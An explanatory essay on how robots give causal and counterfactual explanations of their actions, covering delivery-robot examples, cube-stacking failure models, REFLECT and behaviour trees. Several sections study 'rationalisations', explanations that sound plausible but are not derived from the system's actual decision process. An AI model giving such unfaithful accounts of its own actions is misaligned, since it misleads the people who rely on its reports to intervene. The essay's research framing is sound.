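# How robots explain their decisions by causes, and how people use the explanations to intervene

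## What it means for a robot to explain its action by causes

A causal explanation of a robot's action answers "why did you do that?" by naming the conditions that produced the action. Research on such explanations belongs to explainable robotics, a branch of explainable artificial intelligence that deals with machines acting in spaces they share with people. The field borrows much of its vocabulary from philosophy. David Lewis defined explaining an event as providing information about its causal history, and *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026), a review of the robotics work, uses his definition.

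An engineer can also make a robot say why it acted without tracing the action's causes. A text generator can take in the scene and the action and write a reason that a sensible person might give. The reason may be correct, but nothing in how the generator works ensures that it is. People usually can't tell from the text whether it is correct, and this starts to matter when somebody acts on it.

### Variables, arrows and forced values

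A causal model consists of variables, arrows showing which variables affect which, and a rule that gives each variable's value from its direct causes. A small invented case has all the parts. An office delivery robot can reach the post room by a short corridor or by a long way round. Its program picks the short corridor only if the corridor door is open and fewer than five people are inside (a ceiling camera supplies the count). The model needs a variable for the door, one for the number of people and one for the route, with arrows from door and people to route, and this rule:

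- route = short, if door = open and people < 5
- route = long, otherwise

A fourth variable, the battery charge, has no arrow to the route because the program never reads it when choosing a route. One afternoon the door is shut, eight people are in the corridor, the battery is at 20 percent, and the robot takes the long route.

A do-operation, or model intervention, sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, treats this as making a new model that differs from the old one only in the rule for that variable, which now just states the value. Suppose the office has a mechanism that shuts the door at four o'clock. Under do(door = open), the door is open in the new model at any time of day, and the program's rule then gives the route. The real door is unaffected. In a human intervention,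 by contrast, a person stops the robot, takes over from it or redirects it. The literature uses "intervention" for both, so they are easy to confuse.

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause into three levels. Questions of association, written P(y | x), are about what you can infer about one thing from seeing another, such as how often the robot goes the long way when the door is shut. Questions of intervention, written P(y | do(x)), are about what happens if somebody forces a value, such as which way the robot will go if you prop the door open. Counterfactual questions are about how a past case would have gone if something had been different, such as whether a robot that went the long way when the door was shut would have gone the short way had the door been open.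 In general, you can't answer a question on a higher level using only information from a lower one. Marfil and colleagues put the robot's version of the everyday question "Why did I do this instead of that?" on the highest level, counterfactuals.

Suppose the corridor fills up late in the day, when people leave, and the battery also runs down late in the day. Long trips will then coincide with low charge in the robot's logs, so P(long | low battery) will be well above P(long | full battery). But setting the battery to full in the model doesn't change the route. "My battery was low" would be a true and natural answer that afternoon, particularly if the long way passes the charging dock, even though the low battery didn't cause the robot to take the long way.

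### Questions with a foil

Someone who asks why a robot took the long way usually expected it to take another route. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) draws on his earlier survey of more than 250 papers in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He says that perhaps its most important finding is that people ask "why P rather than Q?", often without stating Q. In this kind of contrastive question, P is what happened (the fact) and Q is what did not (the foil).

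The foil narrows what the answer needs to include. Miller's example is a program that labels a picture of a bird as a crow. If someone asks why it chose crow rather than magpie, a good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring and leaves out beaks and feathers, which both birds have. The foil also shows the explainer part of the asker's mental model, which is the asker's idea of how the robot decides, used to predict what it will do.

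A good answer can become useless when the foil changes. In an example from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That satisfies somebody who expected her to leave it closed, but not somebody who expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Similarly, a colleague who asks why the delivery robot took the long way instead of the short one needs to hear about the door and the crowd, while one who asks why it didn't wait for the corridor to clear needs to hear that the program has no branch for waiting.

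A counterfactual explanation gives a reason for the action and a change that would have led to a different action, called the foil. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) defines this precisely enough to program for robots controlled by a behaviour tree, whose branching nodes decide which checks and actions run, and in what order. The explanation pairs each true reason with a contradictory statement that would bring about the foil if it were true. To find these pairs, the program applies do-operations to the variables upstream of the action, one variable at a time, and keeps the changes that produce the foil. If no single change does, it tries two changes together, and so on up to a set limit.

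Often, many different changes would alter the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) favors the one that changes values as little as possible, and so describes the closest possible world in which the outcome differs. Its counterfactual statements require less than a causal model does, because they can be made without knowing the causal relationship between reason and outcome.

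### The shut door and the eight people

The table runs the search on the delivery robot. The question is why the long way and not the short one.

| Forced values | Door | People | Battery | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | shut | 8 | 20% | long |
| Battery full | shut | 8 | 100% | long |
| Door open | open | 8 | 20% | long |
| Four people | shut | 4 | 20% | long |
| Door open, four people | open | 4 | 20% | short |

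No single change alters the route. Changing the door and the crowd together does, so the counterfactual explanation has to carry both: the robot went the long way because the door was shut and eight people were inside, and with the door open and four people inside it would have gone the short way. (Four is the closest world. Only half the crowd has to leave.)

Lawyers use a "but-for" test, on which A causes B if B would not have happened but for A. The shut door fails this test as a cause of the detour, and so does the crowd, because either alone would have led the robot to take it. Yet it would be odd to conclude that neither had anything to do with the detour. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure, where an arsonist drops a match, lightning strikes, and either would have burned the forest down. Under his 2015 definition, the match and the lightning together are the cause,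 and each is only part of it. Two earlier definitions by Halpern and Pearl count each as a cause by itself, because they allow a test of the lightning in an imagined situation where no match fell. That seems defensible as an account of causation, but it can mislead a person standing outside the corridor, because it counts the door as a cause by imagining the corridor empty when it is actually crowded.

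Suppose the robot tells her only that the door is shut, which is true but is just part of the cause. She opens the door, and the robot still goes the long way. She may decide that the robot is faulty or that its explanations are worthless, and her mental model is probably worse than before she asked. If the robot had blamed the battery, she would have spent an hour charging it and the robot would still have gone the long way. With the full answer, she can open the door and ask four people to move, or she can look at the eight people and decide that the parcel can go the long way.

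But the verdict on the door depends on how much detail about the program the model includes. Suppose the program checks the door first and checks the headcount only if the door is open. That afternoon the door was shut, so the program never checked the headcount. Halpern gives a similar example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first, and Billy's would have smashed the bottle otherwise. Under Halpern's definition, an analyst may hold other variables at their actual values. Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle, so the analyst keeps that fixed and removes Suzy's throw. The bottle then stays intact, which makes Suzy's throw the cause. By the same reasoning, the shut door caused the detour and the crowd was no part of the cause, because the headcount check never ruled out the corridor. Yet the robot would still have gone the long way if the door had been open,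 because the program would then have checked the headcount and found eight people.

An explanation can correctly report what produced a robot's action and still be bad advice on how to change it. A faithful explanation must report what produced the action, and changing the stated reason must change the action in the way described. "The door was shut; had it been open, I would have gone the short way" meets the first requirement but not the second, because opening the door would not have made the robot go the short way, whatever order the program runs its checks in.

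### Two senses of "post-hoc"

Critics often dismiss an explanation as "post-hoc", a term with two senses. It can mean only that the explanation came after the event. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of ways to explain language-processing networks, uses it for methods that explain a prediction after the network has made it. The term can also mean that the explanation is not derived from the process that made the decision. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes the critics' charge that any match between such an explanation and the system's reasoning is a matter of chance, and that users get "mere rationalisations", meaning plausible accounts of an action that are not derived from what produced it.

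The timing of an explanation does not determine whether it is derived from the causes of the action. Suppose the delivery robot stores the values its program had at half past four, and a manager asks about the detour at noon the next day. A program can reload the stored values, rerun the rule with forced changes and return the answer about the door and the crowd. That explanation is faithful even though it comes most of a day late. The system that Love and colleagues built works along these lines, using a running record of states and actions. A robot could also give a rationalisation before it acts, for example by announcing as it sets off that it is taking the long way to be near the charging dock.

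The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* counts among the critics, raises a harder objection. She argues that an explanation completely faithful to what the original model computes would equal that model. This is a problem for a large neural network, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, but not for the delivery robot, whose rule fits on two lines.

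Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, accept that explanations are approximations and conclude that faithfulness should come in degrees. They suggest, among other things, grading it separately for different regions of the input space. This seems to me the natural way to describe "The door is shut", which would be a good explanation on quiet days and a misleading one whenever five or more people are inside.

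Reading an explanation closely does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge this would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. An engineer can test the delivery robot's explanation by forcing the values and watching the route. With large networks, researchers fall back on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem.

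### Rationales for a frog

The clearest historical case of rationalisation is one that researchers produced deliberately and openly. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl worked with colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology on a program that plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. In *Rationalization*, published in 2018, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) defined "AI rationalization" as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They wrote that the explanations need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process.

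The group wanted rationalisations because a true account of a program's decision can tell a layperson very little. For a game-playing program, that account might be that the chosen move had the highest Q value, meaning the highest expected future reward by the program's own estimate. People need no training to understand a sentence of the kind they use with each other, and the group expected such sentences to bring satisfaction, rapport and willingness to use the machine. They are also quick to produce, which matters when a person is working alongside a robot in real time. People also rationalise their own actions. They often lack access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones on the spot, which others accept as some insight into their minds. The group acknowledged that rationalisations might need to be supplemented with deeper explanations where accuracy mattered. *The Mythos of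 Model Interpretability* (2016) had made the same observation about people and warned that tuning explanations to please their audience could produce misleading but plausible ones.

To build the system, the researchers had 12 people think aloud while playing the game and collected 225 moves, each paired with a spoken reason. They used these to write a grammar that could generate many more such sentences, and trained a neural network to translate a move and the board before and after it into a sentence. On three test maps, the network's sentence matched the right grammar rule between 69 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 percent for always choosing the most common rule. This score measures how well the network produces what a human player would have said in that spot, and gives no information about why the program moved.

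The group then showed 53 adults three robots that behaved identically. One gave rationalisations, one announced its moves without reasons, and one printed numbers. Participants ranked the rationalising robot first most often, and one reported being able to get into its mind.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, dropped the word "rationalization", partly because it suggests making excuses, and trained their system on more than 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players. They built one version that used the whole board and another that used only a seven-by-seven window around the frog, which was all a learning program needed to play the game well. In a study of 128 people, both versions did far better than sentences picked at random. In a second study of 65 people, participants preferred the whole-board version by 48 to 15 on confidence in the agent, by 46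 to 17 as the style they would want from a robot that had just made a mistake, and by 45 to 18 for one that had done something unexpected.

Two details of the design bear on faithfulness. First, the reasons people preferred could draw on parts of the board that a program didn't need in order to play competently. Second, the network supplied reasons for the moves in the 128-person study even though human players had made them. Because the method explains a move the same way regardless of who or what made it, its explanations can't be reports of what caused the move.

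This doesn't refute the work of Ehsan and colleagues, who never promised otherwise. But both papers justify explanation partly by what an operator could do after a failure, while the studies measured how people rated the sentences and didn't require anyone to fix anything. The same gap has since reappeared in vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take images and instructions and output robot movements. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning text that improves performance from reasoning text that reflects the decision.

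### What a person stepping in has to know

Some human interventions require much more explanation than others. Marfil and colleagues report three questions that the roboticists Sakai and Nagai consider central to robot explanation: what are you going to do, how, and why? These correspond fairly well, though not perfectly, to stopping a robot, taking over from it and redirecting it.

To stop a robot, a person mostly needs to know what it is about to do, whether that would do harm, and how long there is to prevent it. Somebody who sees the delivery robot rolling towards an open stairwell doesn't need to know the rule about the corridor. Even an unfaithful explanation, one that misreports the robot's reasoning, might help. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model by highlighting random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong.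 Users would do better with this system than without it, even though the highlights would misreport the model's reasoning every time. Similarly, a robot whose stated reasons turned to gibberish shortly before each failure would help people stop it. So an experiment in which explanations lead to better-timed stops is evidence that they are useful, but very weak evidence that they are faithful.

A person who takes over from a robot does the rest of the job herself, with a joystick or a steering wheel. She needs to know where the robot is, what it is carrying, how much of the task remains, and what it was failing to cope with, because she now has to deal with that problem. If she takes over the delivery robot at the junction and heads for the short corridor, she should know that the door is shut and eight people are behind it. She doesn't need to know that the program's limit is five, because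 its rule no longer controls the robot.

Redirecting a robot means changing its surroundings, instructions or goal so that it does something else while staying in control. A causal explanation helps here because the person needs to know which changes would produce the action she wants, and whether one is enough or several must happen together. She also needs to know which changes she can make. She can easily open a door, but she may be unable to clear a corridor during a fire drill. In that case she could change the instruction instead, for example by telling the robot to wait ten minutes, if its program can accept that. A counterfactual search does not by itself identify which changes are feasible. Love and colleagues call this property actionability. They list it among the properties their method does not account for, and suggest that further restrictions on the search could add it.

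## A robot arm that explains why its stack of cubes fell

A programmer could write the delivery robot's rule in two lines, but can't write down whether a cube released above another cube will stay there, because that depends on physics. A robot that explains a fallen cube therefore has to learn its causal model from experience. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) of Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg trained such a model on simulated drops and used it to explain the failures of two real robots. Here somebody asks about something that happened to a cube rather than about a choice the robot made, as the office worker did.

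### Twenty thousand dropped cubes

The model for cube stacking has six variables:

- xOff and yOff, the horizontal distances between the centres of the two cubes when the robot lets go
- dropOff, the gap between the upper and the lower cube at that moment
- colorUp and colorDown, the colours of the cubes
- onTop, whether the upper cube rests on the lower one afterwards

The cubes measure 5 cm along each edge. A physics simulation with 500 tables running in parallel produced 20,000 drops. For each drop, it randomly chose the horizontal offsets between −3 and 3 cm, the gap between 0.4 and 10 cm, and the colours from a set of four.

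Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro can call the links they found causal because of the random draws. In the simulation, only the draw determines the height, so there can be no hidden common cause like the time of day in the delivery robot's logs. Medical researchers randomise treatments for the same reason.

Learning then takes two steps. First an algorithm named Grow-Shrink looks for the arrows by testing which variables stay statistically related once it takes the others into account. It found arrows to onTop from xOff, yOff and dropOff, and none from the colours. The second step fills in the probabilities. The result is a causal Bayesian network, a causal model whose rules are probabilities, and it factorises so that each variable depends only on its direct causes:

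P(all six) = P(xOff) · P(yOff) · P(dropOff) · P(colorUp) · P(colorDown) · P(onTop | xOff, yOff, dropOff)

The explanations use only the last factor. Many algorithms of this kind can't handle a continuous cause of a yes-or-no effect, so the researchers first divided each distance into intervals with equal numbers of drops, five for each horizontal offset and seven for the height. The last factor is then a table of 5 × 5 × 7 = 175 entries, each giving the share of drops in that combination of intervals where the cube stayed on. Each entry is based on about 114 drops on average.

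Each training example needs only a label for success or failure. An earlier system by Das, Banerjee and Chernova learned to explain six kinds of failure from 2,100 moments, each labeled with its cause. Labels of that kind take more work to provide.

### From a fallen cube to a sentence

In one of the paper's examples, the robot releases a cube 1.5 cm off centre in the x direction from a height of 5 cm, and the cube falls. The robot detects the failure by comparing the outcome with a list of successful outcomes that its designers supply. Here the list has one entry, onTop = true.

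The program converts the measurements into intervals and looks up the probability of success for those intervals, which is 0.58. Like the behaviour-tree program of Love and colleagues, it then runs a breadth-first search, which tries single changes before combinations. Each change is a do-operation that moves one variable to another interval. The search stops at the first setting with a predicted success probability above 0.8.

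| | Released at | Interval | Nearest setting predicted to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| xOff | 1.5 cm | 0.6 to 1.8 cm | unchanged |
| yOff | 0 cm | −0.6 to 0.6 cm | unchanged |
| dropOff | 5 cm | 4.5 to 5.9 cm | 3.2 to 4.5 cm |
| Predicted success | | 0.58 | 0.91 |

Only the height differs, so the explanation is "The upper cube was stacked too high." In another example, the cube was 2 cm too far forward and 8 cm up, with a predicted success of 0. The search had to change both variables to raise that to 0.85, so the explanation includes both faults.

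In the first example, centring the cube in the x direction would also have brought the prediction above 0.8. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro acknowledge that the explanation given depends on the order in which the search tries the variables. "Too high" and "too far to the side" are equally good explanations by the method's standard, but a person working under a low shelf might be able to use only one of them.

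According to the model, a cube released like this one has a 0.58 probability of staying on, so the height alone can't fully explain why this cube fell.

### The same model on two real robots

The researchers tested the cube model, without retraining it, on a TIAGo service robot with a two-fingered gripper and on a UR3 arm with a suction gripper. Each robot made 180 drops, five at each of 36 positions, and a person recorded whether the cube stayed. The model's predictions matched the real outcomes at 71 percent for the TIAGo and 69 percent for the UR3. This score measures how close the predicted success probabilities were to the observed ones, not how many explanations were right. The two robots' results matched each other at 85 percent, which suggests that much of the error came from the simulation rather than from differences between the robots.

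The largest errors were at the greater heights. Real cubes began to fall at drops of around 2 or 3.5 cm, lower than the model predicted. In the example above, the recommended release height is between 3.2 and 4.5 cm. The explanation "too high" is probably still correct, but a person who lowered the gripper to 4 cm might well see the cube fall again.

A second experiment simulated 800,000 drops of a ball 6.6 cm across into a plate, a bowl or a glass from a height of 40 cm, with containers of varying size and offsets of up to 6 cm. The learned model gave bowls a 69 percent chance of catching the ball, plates 59 percent and glasses 25 percent. The TIAGo robot then dropped a tennis ball 135 times into three real containers, with a 72 percent match between the model and the real drops. The model was most wrong about the plate, overestimating its chance of catching the ball, possibly because the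 real plate wasn't perfectly flat. One of the robot's explanations for a failed drop was that the plate was too small.

### Correcting the placement before the drop

After a failure, the model can show which placement would have worked, so the robot can also consult it before releasing a cube. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) added this step in *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks*. The robot looks up the success probability of its current position and lets go if the probability is above the threshold. Otherwise, it runs the same search. For each variable whose interval the search changed, the robot moves to the middle of the new interval, and it leaves the other variables as they were.

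In 40,000 new simulated drops, 74 percent of the cubes fell without correction and 1.9 percent with it. The test was generous, though, because the uncorrected offsets were random and ranged up to 3 cm, errors that only a very clumsy robot would make. The simulation also contained only cubes and no arm, so every corrected cube started exactly where the program wanted it. The model also wrongly predicted failure for 42 percent of the drops that would have succeeded. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro argue that an unnecessary adjustment does less harm than a fallen tower, which seems right for cubes on a table.

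Towers are harder because a bad placement may not make the tower fail until several actions later. For a tower of four cubes, the researchers ran 800,000 simulations in which three cubes landed one after another on a base, and trained one network on the offsets of all three. Without correction, 81 percent of the towers failed, and with the network's corrections, 20 percent failed. But a network trained on 40,000 examples of only the first placement, and applied to each cube separately, reduced failures to 18 percent.

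The three-cube network's predictions were barely informative. It predicted failure for 97.9 percent of all towers, including about nine in ten of those that would have stood. It was right 82.4 percent of the time, while predicting failure every time would have been right 80.9 percent of the time. So the drop in failures shows that moving cubes towards better positions works, but it is little evidence that the network can tell which towers will fall.

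The three-cube network does better than the smaller one when small errors add up. In one example, each cube sat 1 cm off the one below in both horizontal directions. A single-placement model detected no error in any placement, but on the real robot the tower fell in all three trials, each time at the last cube. The three-cube network gave the tower a 0.4 chance of standing, and centring the first cube in the x direction raised this to 0.88. The corrected tower stood in all three trials. The explanation for the original failure was that the first cube had been too far to the right.

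Simple physics supports the choice of cube. In the x direction, the centres of the three upper cubes lay 1, 2 and 3 cm from the centre of the base, so their centre of mass was 2 cm out, and the edge of the base is at 2.5 cm. Centring the first cube on the one below, and shifting the cubes above with it, brings the centre of mass back to 1 cm. Doing the same with the second or third cube would bring it back only to about 1.3 or 1.7 cm. Physics gives no reason to prefer x to y, since the first cube was just as far off in y, and by symmetry a correction there should have worked equally well.

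### A language model reads the robot's log

A table of placements covers only one kind of action. A robot boiling water in a kitchen can drop the pot, find the sink blocked or turn on the wrong burner, and simulating 20,000 cases of each would be impractical. *REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) uses a language model, GPT-4, to generate explanations, and focuses mainly on the input the model receives.

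The system turns the robot's camera images, sound and gripper readings into text at three levels of detail. The most detailed level lists the relevant objects in every frame, with their states and positions, and labels any sound. The middle level keeps only moments when something changed, a sound began or ended, or the robot finished a subgoal. The least detailed level keeps the last frame of each subgoal.

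GPT-4 first goes through the coarsest level and labels each subgoal as a success or failure. In the boiling-water example, the first five succeeded, but the sixth, putting the pot on the fourth burner, failed at 44 seconds, when the gripper was empty. The system then prompts GPT-4 for the cause, giving it the middle level up to that point. The log includes the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, while the robot was moving to the stove, and GPT-4's explanation is that the robot dropped the pot on the way. If every subgoal succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 checks the plan for a mistake, such as putting the pot on one burner and turning on another.

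The researchers tested this on 100 simulated failures, which they had inserted by hand, and on 30 failures of a real arm steered by a person. Human evaluators judged the explanations correct and informative for 88 percent of the simulated execution errors and 84 percent of the simulated planning errors. Mistakes in perception lowered these figures for the real arm, to 69 percent for execution errors and 79 percent for planning errors. Without sound, the real arm's figure for execution errors fell from 69 to 50 percent, but there were so few real cases that this is a difference of three failures.

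A planner then used the explanation to write a new plan. After execution failures, it completed 34 of 43 tasks with the explanation and 18 without it. After planning failures, it completed 46 of 57 with the explanation and 32 without it. The planner had the final state and the goal in both conditions. In one case, where a cup was blocking the coffee machine, the planner with the explanation moved the cup first, while the one without it repeated the original plan.

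But a more accurate explanation did not always lead to a better repair. The table compares versions of the system on simulated execution failures.

| What GPT-4 received | Explanations judged correct | Tasks completed after replanning |
|---|---|---|
| All levels, questions in stages | 88.4% | 79.1% |
| Only the last frame of each subgoal | 76.7% | 51.2% |
| A log summarised by a language model | 55.8% | 65.1% |
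| All levels, one open question | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| No explanation before replanning | – | 41.9% |

The second version correctly explained many more failures than the third but repaired fewer. This may be because it could identify that the gripper was empty but not that the pot had fallen on the way. That explanation is correct but gives the planner little information for planning a repair.

In Liu and colleagues' system, GPT-4 infers the cause of a failure from the order of events in the log and from general knowledge about kitchens. This gives the system much wider coverage than the cube model, but it never sets a variable to a chosen value to see whether the outcome changes, so the causal claim isn't tested until the new plan succeeds or fails. The system also assumes that nothing moves except through the robot's own actions, so it could misidentify the cause if a flatmate borrowed the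 pot. It handles low-level control errors less well than the cube model, so the two methods tend to fail on different problems. For example, its log would probably record a cube released 1.5 cm off centre only as "above" the other cube.

Newer systems train the explaining model on failures. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) disturbed successful robot movements to create a dataset of about 36,000 failures with step-by-step reasoning, and trained a vision-language model on it to check both plans and their execution. Adding this model to a robot that plans with a language model raised task success in simulation and in the real world. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) uses a diagnosing model to send corrections, as text and as marks drawn on the image, to a vision-language-action model that controls a two-armed robot. The controller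 couldn't follow these marks at first, so the researchers had to find workarounds before the diagnosis was useful.

### Wrong arrows and wide intervals

Both cube papers assume that the learned graph is correct, but their own results give some reasons to doubt it. In the ball experiment, the algorithm found four links among the container's type, size, height and curvature but couldn't determine their directions, so the researchers set the arrows by hand. The argument from randomisation is also weaker in that experiment, because the simulation drew a container type and a single scaling factor, which together determined size and height. The scaling factor is not a variable in the graph, so it is the kind of hidden common cause that randomisation was supposed to rule out.

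Arrows can also depend on how the researchers ran the trials. When Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro sampled low drops more often in the tower experiment, the arrow from drop height to success disappeared. A robot using that network could never explain a failure by saying that it had released the cube too high. The same experiment produced an arrow from the success of the second placement to the success of the third, because the simulation stopped after any failure. That arrow is correct for the experiment, but it comes from the stopping rule rather than from how cubes behave.

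The intervals also cause errors. The outermost interval in the first model covers offsets from 1.8 to 3 cm, but a cube's centre of mass passes the edge of the cube below at 2.5 cm. The model therefore gives the same probability to placements that can balance and placements that can't. In one of the real tower trials, the first cube sat 2 cm off centre. The single-placement model gave it less than a 0.2 chance of staying, but it stayed each time, and the towers fell only later. Narrower intervals would reduce these errors but need more data, and the current probability entries are already a little noisy. The two solutions in the earlier examples, with probabilities of 0.91 and 0.85, are mirror-image placements at the same height and should be equally stable. With about a hundred drops per entry, chance would produce a gap of roughly that size.

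A larger gap would remain even with a better graph, because no arrow in these models points to xOff or dropOff, so they can't explain why the gripper was in the wrong place. A loose joint, a badly calibrated camera and a wrong instruction would all produce the sentence "The upper cube was stacked too high." That may be enough for someone who wants to redirect the robot for one drop, but someone deciding whether to recalibrate the camera needs to know what caused the placement.

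This changes once the robot uses the model to correct itself. If it lowers the gripper because the predicted success was 0.58 and the threshold is 0.8, the prediction caused the movement, and a prediction above the threshold would have left the gripper where it was. An explanation that cites the prediction is faithful to the robot's choice, even when the prediction is wrong. In the false alarms above, the robot would truthfully report that it moved the cube because it predicted a fall, even though the cube would not have fallen.

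### Bad luck as a cause

In his Oxford thesis, *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty*, Cannizzaro (2025) objects that the cube model doesn't represent errors in the robot's sensors and motors, and that its explanations aren't fully counterfactual. Marfil and colleagues likewise place the method at intervention, the middle of Pearl's three levels. The table of probabilities shows how often cubes released from 4 cm stay on, but it can't show whether a particular cube that fell would have stayed on if the robot had released it from 4 cm, because that also depends on whatever disturbed that drop.

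Cannizzaro's program answers the second question in three steps. It infers from the observed outcome which disturbances were likely in that trial, changes the placement in the model, and reruns the trial with the same inferred disturbances. One of his models treats placement error, the difference between where the robot meant to put the block and where it ended up, as a separate possible cause. If a block aimed near the centre falls, the program can set this error to zero and check whether the tower would have stood. If so, much of the responsibility goes to the error and less to the robot's decision, which covers part of the gap behind xOff.

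The thesis also covers cases like the delivery robot's shut door and crowded corridor. If a block is 4 cm off in both directions, the tower still falls when only one is corrected. Cannizzaro uses Halpern's measure of responsibility, 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of other variables that would have to change before this one made a difference. N is 1 for each direction, so each gets one half, and a template turns this into an explanation that both positions were responsible and either was enough to make the tower fall. *Robot Pouring* (2025) applies a probabilistic version of the same theory of causes to spilled liquid, and uses the result to choose different settings for the next attempt.

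Allowing for error also improves decisions. In another part of the thesis, a simulated service robot chose where to put a block by simulating the physics of each option, including its own likely errors. It succeeded in 94.2 percent of 500 trials, compared with 74.4 percent for a simple rule that ignored both physics and error. A real robot succeeded in four of five trials. The simulated robot's placement error had a standard deviation of 1.57 cm. With errors of that size, a robot aiming for the middle of one of the cube model's 1.2 cm intervals would miss the interval about seven times in ten, so it probably wouldn't achieve the reduction from 74 to 1.9 percent.

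Cannizzaro showed the explanations running on a real robot at a public event in June 2024 but did not test them on users, and he accepts that they are only as good as the causal model behind them. *Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (2026) describes a newer system that tries to detect when its model is unreliable. When it rejects a plan, it reports the variable at fault, its value and the range to move it to, excluding corrections outside the conditions its data cover. The range tells an operator how far to lower the gripper, not just that it is too high. In simulation, the system cut failed attempts by 10.3 percent when the learned probabilities were good and by 37 percent when the researchers had degraded them.

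### Learning from explanations that people confirm

All these robots use explanations to repair the task at hand. Marfil and colleagues propose that a robot should also keep a good explanation and learn from it. In their imagined case, a robot is carrying an object behind a person when it hits a pothole it hasn't seen, and the object falls. The robot has been simulating its movements as it makes them, and the sudden tilt doesn't match the simulation's prediction, so it searches for possible causes. This search may draw on stored knowledge or a language model. The robot then simulates the event with each possible cause, trying potholes of different widths and depths, and keeps the one whose simulated sensor readings best match the recorded ones. It gives this explanation to the person, whose confirmation or correction helps decide what it learns.

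Nobody has yet tested this scheme as a whole, and the last step looks the riskiest. The person was walking ahead and may not have seen the pothole either. If she agrees only because the explanation sounds likely, the robot will store a rationalisation as knowledge and use it to predict the next fall. Replaying the recorded sensor data offers some protection, since the robot can use it to reject a cause before telling anyone about it.

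## A robot that answers "why this and not that?" from its control program

The cube-stacking robots had to learn their causal models from thousands of drops. But a robot's control program usually already contains the rules it uses to choose its actions, and Love and colleagues build the causal model from that program. Their method works on behaviour trees and answers contrastive questions, such as why a robot ended an exercise instead of repeating it.

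### How a behaviour tree runs

Game developers used behaviour trees to control characters before roboticists adopted them. The program sends a signal, called the tick, to the top node at regular intervals. A node that receives the tick either passes it to its children or does some work itself, then returns Success, Failure or Running to its parent. Running means that the node hasn't finished. A node that the tick hasn't reached has the value Invalid.

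The nodes at the ends of the branches, the leaves, do the work. Condition nodes check something, and action nodes carry out a command. The control nodes above them determine which leaves run:

- A sequence node ticks its children from left to right and stops at the first one that doesn't return Success. It succeeds only if all of them do.
- A fallback node also goes from left to right, but stops at the first child that doesn't return Failure. It fails only if all of them do.

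The delivery robot's program fits in a tree with six nodes:

- fallback: choose a route
  - sequence: try the short corridor
    - condition: the door is open
    - condition: fewer than five people are inside
    - action: take the short corridor
  - action: take the long way

On the afternoon with the shut door and the eight people, the door check returns Failure. The sequence then returns Failure too, without running the headcount check, so the fallback node ticks its second child and the robot takes the long way.

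### Naming the parent node

The tree already contains one kind of answer to "why?", because each node runs as part of its parent's task. Han, Giger and colleagues (2021), in *Building the Foundation of Robot Explanation Generation Using Behavior Trees*, used this to explain a mobile robot that collects gearbox parts. To answer "Why are you doing this?", their program starts at the running node and climbs until it reaches a node with a different name. It skips decorators, nodes that modify a single child, for example by retrying it. It then puts the two names into a template, so a robot looking at the table can answer that it is doing so to detect the screw.

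This answer is quick and reads naturally, and it is faithful in a limited way, since the robot would not have looked at the table if the parent node hadn't run. But the purpose it gives is only the label a programmer gave that node. Renaming the node would change the explanation without changing the robot's behavior.

With this method, the delivery robot would explain that it takes the long way in order to choose a route, which doesn't help somebody who expected the short one. Han and colleagues have a separate procedure for failures, which looks for children of a fallback node that failed before another child succeeded. Here it would identify the door check, the only leaf that returned Failure. That answer is incomplete, because the robot would still take the long way if a person opened the door.

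### A causal model built from the tree

To answer a question with a foil, Love and colleagues' method needs a record of what happened and a model of what could have happened instead. The record is an episodic memory, which stores every change to the state variables as the robot runs, along with the return value and chosen action of each node that executes. Each node execution counts as one time step, so a question can refer to an exact moment.

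The model has up to three variables for each node: whether it executed, what it returned and, for an action node, which action it chose. The rules for passing the tick give most of the arrows between them:

- Whether a node executes affects what it returns, because a node that doesn't execute has the value Invalid.
- Whether a parent executes determines whether its leftmost child does.
- What a child returns determines whether the next child executes. Under a sequence node it must return Success, and under a fallback node it must return Failure.
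- What the children return determines what their parent returns.

A program can draw all these arrows automatically, but they don't connect the tree to the world. To do that, the designers have to list which state variables each leaf reads, which it can change and which actions it can choose. They also supply a state model of how the variables affect one another, for instance how a person's confusion affects their engagement.

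A node that both reads and changes a variable would create a loop, which this kind of causal model can't contain. The algorithm therefore makes a new copy of the variable whenever its value could change within a tick. Arrows run from the old copy, X⁽⁰⁾, to the node's decision and from the decision to the new copy, X⁽¹⁾.

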